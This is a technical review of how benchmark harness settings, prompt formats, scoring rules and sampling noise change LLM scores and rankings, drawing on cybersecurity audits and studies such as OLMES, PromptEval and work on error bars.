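RedSage-Bench, one of the eight benchmarks, uses a line break as its stop sequence, so the harness cuts off the model's output at the first one. This works for a model that immediately answers with a letter, but Qwen3.6 starts with its reasoning and reaches a line break before it gives any answer, so it scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence and raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048, the model could finish its reasoning and scored 85.9%. The higher limit probably contributed to the gain, but it would not have helped with the stop sequence in place.

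The released code for another benchmark, SecEval, limits the model's answers to five tokens. The auditors used GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness stored the error messages as answers, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Temperature mattered most for a model that already had trouble with the answer format. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its code doesn't set one and in practice always takes the most probable token. Primus-Merged, one of the specialised models, scored 17.2% with the code's settings because it often continued the instructions instead of answering. With the paper's settings it scored 57.2%. Eight of the other nine models changed by 3 points or less.

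The extraction rule may miss an answer even when it is in the model's output. RedSage-Bench's code applies three rules to the same output without designating one as the official score. Primus-Merged scores 0.3% if the whole output must match the correct answer and 80.0% if only the beginning must, because it usually gives a letter and then keeps writing.

The most extreme score in the audit comes from a CTI-Bench task that asks which type of weakness lies behind a software vulnerability. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to 2 of 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's code ignores unreadable answers, so it reported 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

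Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when the auditors reran the task with standardised settings, so neither figure is a fair measure of the model. Some of its earlier outputs were empty, and one just repeated a single number. The released code was meant for commercial chat services and has no chat template for a model that runs locally, so the auditors had to supply one. Generation probably failed, and no extraction rule could have recovered those answers.

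Counting unreadable answers as wrong is still the safer rule. If the harness leaves them out of the average, a model can score higher by giving readable answers only to the questions it is likely to get right.

### Written answers against probabilities

RedSage-Bench can also be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The table compares this method with two ways of scoring written answers, for the eight models whose probabilities the auditors could see. The first column uses one of the benchmark's own extraction rules, without the faulty stop sequence. The last column gives results from the auditors' standardised harness, averaged over the benchmark's five tasks. Guessing would score about 25%.

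| Model | Written, benchmark's rule | Probabilities | Written, standardised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9 | 84.1 | 85.7 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

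Gemma-4 scores 27 points higher than Qwen3.6 when scoring uses probabilities, but 40 points lower when it uses written answers. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is always preferable.

The last column suggests why the methods give different scores. Gemma-4's written score rises to match its probability score with a better setup, so the first setup failed to collect correct answers that the model could give. Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-20B are reasoning models. Probability scoring measures a model's choice before it has done any reasoning, which probably explains why GPT-OSS-20B scores close to chance that way and 84.7 in the standardised harness. Probability scoring suits base models, but it can badly understate a reasoning model's ability.

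### What changed in the standardised harness

The auditors' harness, Sayf-Eval, uses the same rules wherever the benchmarks allow. Each model gets its own chat template, a temperature of 0, no stop sequence and a token limit suited to the task. The harness deletes the model's reasoning and sends the rest to a judge model, GPT-5.4, which finds the final answer and marks it right or wrong. The judge has instructions not to guess what the model meant or repair its answer, and unreadable answers count as wrong.

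The average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight. On the 100 computer security questions from MMLU, all four specialised models fell three to seven places, so someone who had chosen one of them for its rank might have chosen a different model.

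GPT-5.4 is the exception among the ten only because the ranking uses its repaired SecEval score of 81.4%. If the auditors had started from the 0.3% that the released settings produced, it would have moved from last place to first.

Chance in the selection of questions does not explain these shifts in rank. The researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But they generated the answers only once, so they can't say how much the ranks would vary from run to run.

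The rankings changed most on the MMLU questions, where the old and new rankings have a correlation of −0.47 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). This overstates the fault in MMLU's official procedure, which compares probabilities. The auditors based their "original" ranking on written answers instead, partly because the necessary probabilities are not available for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

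Berriche and colleagues present the harness as a diagnostic tool and acknowledge that four of its rules are open to dispute:

- A model judge reads the answers, where each benchmark's own extraction rule could do so.
- Unreadable answers count as wrong.
- Naming a hacker group related to the correct one earns no credit. CTI-Bench's more lenient rule would raise one model's score on that task by 30 points.
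- Written answers replace probabilities, which moves Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 in opposite directions.

Like the old rankings, the new ones depend on the scoring rules used. They are better where the old setup was plainly broken, as with the failed requests to GPT-5.4. Whether to give credit for a related hacker group depends on what the benchmark should measure, which cannot be determined by a harness.

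### Separating readability from accuracy

When a change of format lowers a score, the model may have given worse answers, or the harness may have failed to read them. If unreadable answers count as wrong, then

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

If 80% of the answers a harness can extract are correct, the model scores 80% when the harness can extract an answer from every response, but 40% when it can do so for only half of them and marks the rest wrong.

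Mehta (2026) measured both effects in *Format Sensitivity Index*. He tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, including ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and asked for answers in five formats: plain text, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. Each task had 200 questions, and he ran each question five times per model and format, for a total of 140,000 answers. He padded the shorter prompts with spaces to keep the prompts similar in length.

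The Format Sensitivity Index is a model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst, much like the spread that FormatSpread estimates. A second index is the same difference calculated for the share of readable answers. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
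| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 had particular trouble with JSON. Only 2.8% of its JSON answers were readable, and 0.7% were correct. The instructions asked for a bare JSON object, but 85.3% of its outputs began with code-block markers. For Qwen-2.5-72B, readability hardly changed, so its 2.4-point range must come from differences in its answers, some of them due to chance.

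Mehta concludes that failures to follow the format cause most of the variation. Across all combinations of model, task and format, and after controlling for each of the three, a 10-point rise in readability goes with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this link comes from the scoring rule, because an unreadable answer can never count as correct. The regression therefore can't rule out that some formats also make models reason worse. Comparing accuracy among readable answers would be a better test, although the few answers that remain readable in a bad format may not be typical.

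The token limit is another problem, because Mehta allowed only 24 tokens per answer, fewer than many models need for one sentence of reasoning. When the format asked for reasoning first, some models may have run out of tokens before they reached the answer. The limit may therefore account for some of the measured sensitivity to format.

### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring problem?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. In their view, a model often gives the same answer to differently worded prompts but expresses it in a different form, which a strict rule then marks wrong. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

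The conventional method of scoring ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities of the options. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged across the prompt templates from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and the judge marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings became more stable too. This table gives the average correlation between the rankings of models under two different templates.

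| Benchmark | Probabilities, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The judge reduced the standard deviation even for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the greater stability was not just due to newer models. A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

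However, the multiple-choice results do not isolate the effect of strict scoring. The conventional method uses probabilities while the judge reads written answers, so both the output being scored and the way it is scored change. Several templates also ask for a phrase such as "The answer is" before the choice, so a method that looks for a bare letter at the start of the reply would be measuring something the prompt had told the model not to write. This supports the view that the conventional scores are misleading, but it is weaker evidence of how often a strict rule rejects a correct written answer. RedSage-Bench provides clearer evidence of that, since Primus-Merged's score rose from 0.3% to 80.0% on identical text.

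The rankings are also less stable than they appear in the last column. On GPQA, the correlation is only 0.50 for the four models that the researchers scored both ways. It rises to 0.90 when they add three commercial models, perhaps because models that differ widely in strength are easy to rank under any template.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark every time, and on GPQA only 52% did. On the rest, the prompt changed whether the model was right, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average. Some of this variation is expected on GPQA, because its questions are so hard that a model often has to guess.

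The cybersecurity audit provides evidence that scoring alone does not explain the changes in model rankings. Berriche and colleagues applied one fixed extraction rule to the answers from both the original and the standardised runs. On AthenaBench, a benchmark about cyber threats, the two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. Switching from that rule to the model judge on the standardised answers barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.99). On five of the eight benchmarks, the new prompts and decoding settings reordered the models more than the new scoring did.

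Model judges also make mistakes. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge agreed almost perfectly with the students on most benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The students agreed with one another about as much (0.69), so the difficulty is partly in deciding what counts as correct.

The judge in the cybersecurity audit was right in all 80 cases that the researchers chose at random, and in 113 of the 120 they chose for being difficult. Its errors included crediting a model with an answer the model had not settled on and missing an answer in messy text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the judge on 99.6% of verdicts overall.

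A judge can make a score more sensitive to the prompt. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own ARC-Challenge answers, its score had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across prompt templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

Whether a judge should excuse a badly formatted answer depends on the purpose of the test. None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks is meant to test formatting, so a lenient judge is reasonable there. But a company that feeds a model's JSON output into other software needs to know that Phi-4 usually fails to produce JSON as asked. Mehta recommends publishing the share of unreadable answers, as do Berriche and colleagues, so that readers can tell whether a model scored poorly because it answered wrongly or because it didn't follow the format.

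## What variance a shared setup removes and what it leaves

Two teams that use the same questions, prompt and scoring rule should get nearly the same score for a given model. They may still misjudge which of two models is better. To see why, it helps to split a score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + setup effect + interaction + question-sampling error + run-to-run noise

The overall average is the mean score across all the models and setups in a comparison. The model effect is how far one model's average lies above or below the overall average, and the setup effect is how far one setup's average does. The interaction is what a particular model gains or loses under a particular setup beyond those two effects. Question-sampling error arises because a benchmark includes only some of the possible questions. Run-to-run noise arises because a model can answer the same prompt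 differently on different runs.

If models A and B share a setup, the setup effect is the same in both scores and cancels when we subtract one from the other:

gap = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + difference in chance errors

The interaction remains because it differs from model to model.

### An invented example

Suppose we test two models in three prompt formats and, to keep things simple, there is no chance error.

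| Format | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| 2 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
| 3 | 66 | 61 | +5 |
| Average | 66 | 64 | +2 |

If each developer chooses a format separately, the reported gap can range from −4 (A in format 2, B in format 1) to +9 (A in format 1, B in format 3). A shared format narrows this range to between −3 and +5, but a standard that happened to fix format 2 would still rank the wrong model first, if we treat the average over formats as the truth.

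We can measure how much each effect contributes by squaring it and adding up the squares over the six scores. The total is 52, with 27 from the formats, 19 from the interaction and only 6 from the models. A shared format removes the 27 due to formats but leaves the 19 due to the interaction.

Sharing helps only to the extent that the same formats suit both models. If each developer picks a format at random, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two models' variances across formats, here 10.7 + 4.7 = 15.3 (after rounding). If both use the same random format, we subtract twice the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

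variance of the gap = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is 1.3, so the variance falls to 12.7 and the standard deviation only from 3.9 to 3.6 points. We should expect a similarly modest benefit from sharing punctuation and spacing, because their effects correlate weakly between models. Sharing matters far more for a choice such as listing the answer options, which raised three models' ARC-Challenge scores by at least 11 points each. Much of that effect cancels when the models share a setup.

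### How stable OLMES scores are

Gu and colleagues tested the stability of their own standard by comparing it with three variants on five base models and three tasks, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The first variant used a bracket instead of a full stop after each option letter, added a line break before the answer, and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". The second replaced three of the five solved examples with new ones chosen under the same rules. The third combined the first two.

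For each model and task, they compared the average of the four scores with the standard score. The largest difference was 1.4 points, and most were below 1. They conclude that OLMES scores are quite stable under small changes.

This comparison makes the scores look steadier than they are. The standard score is itself one of the four in the average, which pulls the two numbers together, and ups and downs among the variants cancel out. The individual scores vary more:

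| Task | Model | Standard | New wording | New examples | Both | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Pythia-1B | 40.4 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 2.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama2-7B | 57.8 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama3-8B | 77.2 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama2-7B | 84.0 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma2-2B | 84.3 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 1.5 |

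Pythia-1B has the widest range of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the median range is 1.5 points.

The OpenBookQA results show both a setup effect and an interaction. The new wording lowered the scores of all five models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and much of that effect would cancel when the models are compared. The new examples lowered Llama2-7B's score by 2.6 points and raised Llama3-8B's by 1.6, which widened the gap between them from 19.4 to 23.6 points.

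None of these changes affects the order of the five models on OpenBookQA or PIQA. On ARC-Easy, Gemma2-2B leads Llama2-7B by 0.3 points in the standard setup and by 0.5 with new examples, but trails by 1.2 with the new wording and by 1.6 with both changes. All four gaps are small enough to be due to chance. OLMES seems stable enough to separate models that are several points apart, at least under variants this mild, but a lead of 1 or 2 points may depend on a prompt detail as small as a bracket.

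Gu and colleagues also report standard errors of 0.8 to 2.2 points and treat them as a bound on how far the scores vary. But standard errors estimate how much a score would change with different questions, and all four setups used the same questions. The wording therefore adds uncertainty that the standard errors don't include.

### When rankings change

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to popular multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, for instance reordering the options or changing how the harness selects the model's answer. Some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Eight places was the worst case, and when many models have nearly equal scores, a difference of a point or two can move a model several places.

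Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied the wording of instructions on a much larger scale. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 240 wordings per task for LMentry, a set of simple language puzzles, and 175 for BIG-Bench Hard. They then tested up to 16 instruction-tuned models with every wording and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, using Kendall's W:

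W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all m wordings, R̄ is the average of these sums, and n is the number of models. W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking. If the rankings are unrelated, the models have similar sums and W is close to 0.

On the LMentry tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, and on BIG-Bench Hard from 0.63 to 0.87. T0pp ranked first of 11 models on one BIG-Bench Hard task with one wording and ninth with another. The effect of a wording change can also depend on the model. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

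These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error can be as high as 5 points, and chance alone would change the order of models of similar ability. The BIG-Bench answers also had to match the official text exactly, so part of the effect may come from strict scoring rather than wrong answers. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

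Tests of social bias show similar instability in newer models. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two fairness benchmarks. The study combined 11 ways of presenting the answer options with two output orders (answer first or reasons first) and ran each of the 22 resulting prompt constructions five times. For every model and question category, it calculated the share of score variation that came from the prompt rather than from repeated runs.

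| Score | Median share due to the prompt |
|---|---|
| BBQ, bias when the passage settles the answer | 55% |
| BBQ, bias when it does not | 61% |
| Difference-Awareness, treating groups differently where appropriate | 90% |
| Difference-Awareness, sensitivity to context | 85% |

With 22 groups of five runs, chance alone would give the prompt about 19% of the variance, so the effect is real in most cases. However, the analysis compares variation between prompts with variation between repeated runs for one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether the prompt matters more than the choice of model. The prompt's share also depends on how noisy the runs are. If a model gives almost the same answers every time, the share can be near 100% even if the prompt changes its score very little.

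Tang and colleagues also report that the strongest bias score for one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, was 57 times the weakest in the same category (+0.122 and −0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1). The ratio is large and the change of sign means little because the second score is almost zero. Still, a change from noticeable bias to none is enough to alter a conclusion about the model.

The rankings are stronger evidence of interaction. In the four categories for which Tang and colleagues plot rankings, models often move between the top and the bottom as the prompt changes. The researchers propose observing how models behave in conversations with each other instead.

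### One fixed prompt or an average over many

If no single prompt is right, an evaluator can use many and summarise the results. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the summary should depend on the purpose. A company building one product can pick the best prompt for each model, so it should compare maximum scores, preferably after checking the chosen prompt on new questions. The developer of a general model should report the average over many wordings. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score, with all values between 0 and 1:

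combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best wording but averaged only 0.17 across wordings, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. Its maximum tied for first place, but a user with an ordinary wording would have got a much lower score.

Averaging over formats reduces the interaction but doesn't remove it. If we draw k formats at random from a large pool and use them for both models, the part of the gap's standard deviation that comes from the formats shrinks by a factor of √k. In the invented example, four formats would reduce it from 3.6 points to 1.8.

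Testing a model on many prompt wordings can be too expensive. Mizrahi and colleagues needed 24,000 answers per model for a typical LMentry task, compared with 100 for a single wording, and they left out GPT-4 because a full run would have cost thousands of dollars. For four older OpenAI models, they used a cheaper method that gave each question a randomly chosen wording. One pass takes as many answers as an ordinary test and still estimates the average score over all wordings. They repeated it 20 times to make the estimate more precise.

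PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, also estimates the best, worst and typical scores. It borrows a method from educational testing. Each template i gets a number θᵢ for how well it works with the model, each question j gets a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

PromptEval spreads a limited number of answers evenly over templates and questions and finds the values that best fit the results. To estimate a template's score, it uses the actual scores for the questions it asked and predicted probabilities for the rest. On MMLU, testing 100 templates in full would take 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval accurately estimates the distribution of scores from about 28,000, the number needed for two ordinary runs.

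The formula assumes that switching templates changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. A template that lowers accuracy only on questions with long answer options, for example, would violate this assumption, and the predictions could then be wrong.

Gu and colleagues considered averaging over the standard setup and its three variants, but decided that differences mostly below 1 point didn't justify four times the computation. That is reasonable for a developer who tests a model hundreds of times during training, but less convincing for a published comparison of two close models, where the gap matters more than either score. Averaging the four ARC-Easy results puts Llama2-7B half a point ahead of Gemma2-2B, while the standard setup puts it 0.3 points behind. Random wordings and PromptEval also show that averaging over prompts can take fewer runs than there are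 prompts.

Evaluations that use many prompts still need a standard, because the result depends on which prompts are in the pool. The OpenAI models scored higher with the benchmark's original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. Two teams with different pools could get different scores, as two teams with different single prompts do now, though the difference would probably be smaller.

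### Errors from a limited number of questions

A fixed set of questions hides another source of error. Every team that follows OLMES uses the same 1,000 HellaSwag questions, so their scores agree, but a different 1,000 would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population that nobody has seen. If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, its standard error is

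SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score the model would get on the whole population lies within 1.96 standard errors of its measured score.

To compare two models, an evaluator could combine their standard errors:

unpaired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This formula is right if the models answered different questions. If they answered the same ones, it ignores the fact that hard questions tend to be hard for both. The paired version starts from the difference d between the two marks on each question, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise:

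paired SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A alone is right on 60, B alone is right on 40, and on the other 900 both are right or both are wrong, so A leads by 2.0 percentage points. The per-question difference d has variance 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, which gives a paired standard error of 1.0 point. The 95% interval for the lead runs from just above 0 to 4.0, so the lead is just significant. If both models score about 80%, the unpaired standard error is 1.8 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5, so the same lead is far from significant.

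The paired formula gains its precision in the same way as a shared prompt format, by subtracting what the two models have in common:

paired SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the models' marks, about 0.69 in this example. Pairing helps much more here than it did with the invented formats because questions usually have a clear order of difficulty for all models. However, pairing requires the mark for each question, and most reports publish only totals, which is a good reason to release the individual answers.

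Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is not true of some benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86.

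An evaluator can also work out in advance how many questions a test needs. If the harness computes one fixed score per question, then to detect a true gap δ with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

Miller assumes a plausible variance of 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point gap requires about 969 questions. In the example above, where the variance is 0.1, a test of 1,000 questions could reliably detect a gap of 2.8 points but would miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time. Reliably detecting a 1-point gap would require almost 8,000 questions.

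OLMES uses only 1,000 questions from larger benchmarks. Gu and colleagues justify this by saying that prompt format matters more than extra questions, which holds if every team uses its own prompt. Once all teams follow the standard, the main setup effect is gone. The variations in Gu and colleagues' own test were about as large as the sampling error, so extra questions become more useful. Ai2 later decided to use full test sets where it could, which fits this reasoning.

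### Noise between runs

When a model writes out its answers at a temperature above zero, its score changes from run to run. Miller separates this from question sampling. If x is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, σ² is the variance of its mark on that question over repeated attempts, and K is the number of attempts per question, the variance of the score is

variance = (Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n

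Suppose x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ², the variance of a single attempt's score on a given question, is 1/6, so randomness in the attempts accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Two attempts per question reduce the total by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

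Many setups instead fix the temperature at zero, which makes repeated runs agree. Miller warns against doing this merely to reduce noise. In the simplest case, a true-or-false question, the model then always gives its more probable answer. Each question's expected score x becomes 0 or 1, and Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single attempt at the original temperature (1/12 + 1/6), so the score is no more precise than before. All the variance now comes from differences between questions, so repeating the test cannot reveal or reduce it. A harness that can read the probability of the right answer directly avoids run-to-run noise without this side effect.

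Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical results either. Gu and colleagues note that the batch size or the type of graphics processor can change the rounding of numbers inside a model, which can change its answer when two options are almost tied. These effects can be serious on small mathematics tests.

Training also adds noise. Two models trained by the same recipe from different random starting values will score differently, so a real difference between two models may not reflect a real difference between two methods. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The table shows the standard deviation across the ten models. The standard errors are the reported 95% margins divided by 1.96.

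| Benchmark | Average score | Deviation across training runs | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, completion formulation | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice formulation | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

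Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between training runs as generally well below the 95% margin, which is almost two standard errors wide. But on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU in the multiple-choice formulation, the runs vary more than a single standard error would suggest.

When two recipes are compared using one model each, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is √2 times the figure in the table, because both models vary. On ARC-Challenge that is 1.1 points, so two models from the same recipe would differ by more than 2.2 points about one time in twenty. All ten models saw their training data in the same order, and varying the order might have increased the spread. A shared setup does not remove this noise, but the choice of setup can reduce it. On MMLU, the deviation is 0.57 points in the multiple-choice formulation and 0.22 in the completion formulation. Researchers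 can also train more models or choose a steadier benchmark.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that low noise alone does not make a benchmark good. The variance of a right-or-wrong mark is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and it is largest when p is 0.5. A test on which a model is guessing among four options therefore looks less noisy than one on which it gets half the questions right. In eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, MMLU was among the least noisy benchmarks, and HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were the noisiest. The difference remained after correcting for the level of the scores.

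The same problem affects the signal-to-noise ratio that Madaan and colleagues use to recommend answer probabilities over plain accuracy. They divide the average score by its deviation across runs. Multiple-choice MMLU has a ratio of 348 with probabilities and 52 with accuracy, yet the models were at chance level on both measures. A steady score is useful only if it also rises as the model improves. On most benchmarks the probabilities do rise more steadily during training, which is a better reason to use them.

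### Models and agent scaffolds

For agents, the setup also includes the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) split the variance into almost the same parts as above. They ran five open models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Because the tasks were always the same, question sampling is not a separate part.

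| Source of variation | Average over four kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction | 12% |
| Run-to-run noise | 18% |

The interaction's share is probably too high. With 25 pairs and only three runs of each, noise does not average out completely, and chance alone would be expected to produce nearly 6 of the 12 percentage points. But some reversals are large. On finding facts in long patient histories, Gemma4-26B led GPT-OSS-120B by 13 points in the scaffold ZeroClaw and trailed it by 11 in another, Hermes. The scaffolds differed mainly in how often a run produced a usable answer. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its accuracy usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

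A larger study found that the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks using Harbor, an open library for running agents in sealed environments. Each model ran in a general scaffold called Terminus-2 and in its own developer's product, such as Codex for OpenAI's models. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

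This ratio depends heavily on which models are tested. The Harbor study's eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues' models were closer in ability, and when they considered only three of them, the scaffold mattered more than the model on the patient-history tasks. Even in the Harbor study, where scores spanned 45.1 points, the average gap between models adjacent in the ranking was only 6.4 points, less than the range across scaffolds. Someone choosing between a large model and a small one can mostly ignore the scaffold, but it matters when the models are similar.

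The Harbor study also can't fully separate the interaction between model and scaffold, because each developer's product ran only that developer's models. If Codex suits OpenAI's models unusually well, the results would look the same as if Codex were a good scaffold in general.

A shared setup also leaves faulty tasks in place. When reviewers examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 of the Harbor benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third as broken. In four tasks from one benchmark, the converted version never triggered the events that the marking program was waiting for, so every agent failed. Such faults affect all models alike, but they shrink the differences between their scores. If a third of a test's tasks are impossible, a 9-point gap on the sound tasks becomes a 6-point gap overall.

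## Which post-training gains survive a shared harness

Post-training is the training a base model receives after it has learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. For mathematics, a program can assign the reward by checking the final answer.

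A paper on a new post-training method usually reports how many points the method adds. That gain can mislead if the scores are noisy, if the evaluation setup happens to suit the model trained with the new method, or if the researchers trained the comparison model badly. A shared harness helps with the setup and repeated runs help with the noise, but neither corrects for a badly trained comparison model.

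### Noise in mathematics scores

In early 2025, many groups reported that RL had improved the mathematical reasoning of small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of 21 open reasoning models tested them. The developers used at least seven toolkits, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some averaged 64 runs and others ran the test once.

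Many of these papers rely on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and AMC'23, a set of 40 easier ones. One more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one test condition at a time to see how much each matters.

| What changed | Largest effect reported, in points |
|---|---|
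| Random seed, 20 runs per model | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer, five clusters | 8 |
| Toolkit, LightEval or Evalchemy | 4.5 |

Top-p limits random decoding to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their combined probability to reach p. Higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy but less stable scores. Low limits on answer length and missing chat templates lowered scores.

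The paper describes the 5 to 15 points between seeds as a standard deviation, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed about 9 points, so the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. The measured effect of the computer is partly noise. With the study's usual ten runs per cluster, the best and worst of five clusters would differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

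The paper's text reports differences of 1 to 2 points between toolkits, but neither of the two models in its table fits that range. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 in both LightEval and Evalchemy, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2 in LightEval and 17.7 in Evalchemy. Each score averages only three runs, and chance would often produce a difference of 2 or 3 points for s1.1-7B, so its 4.5-point difference at most suggests that the choice of toolkit affects scores.

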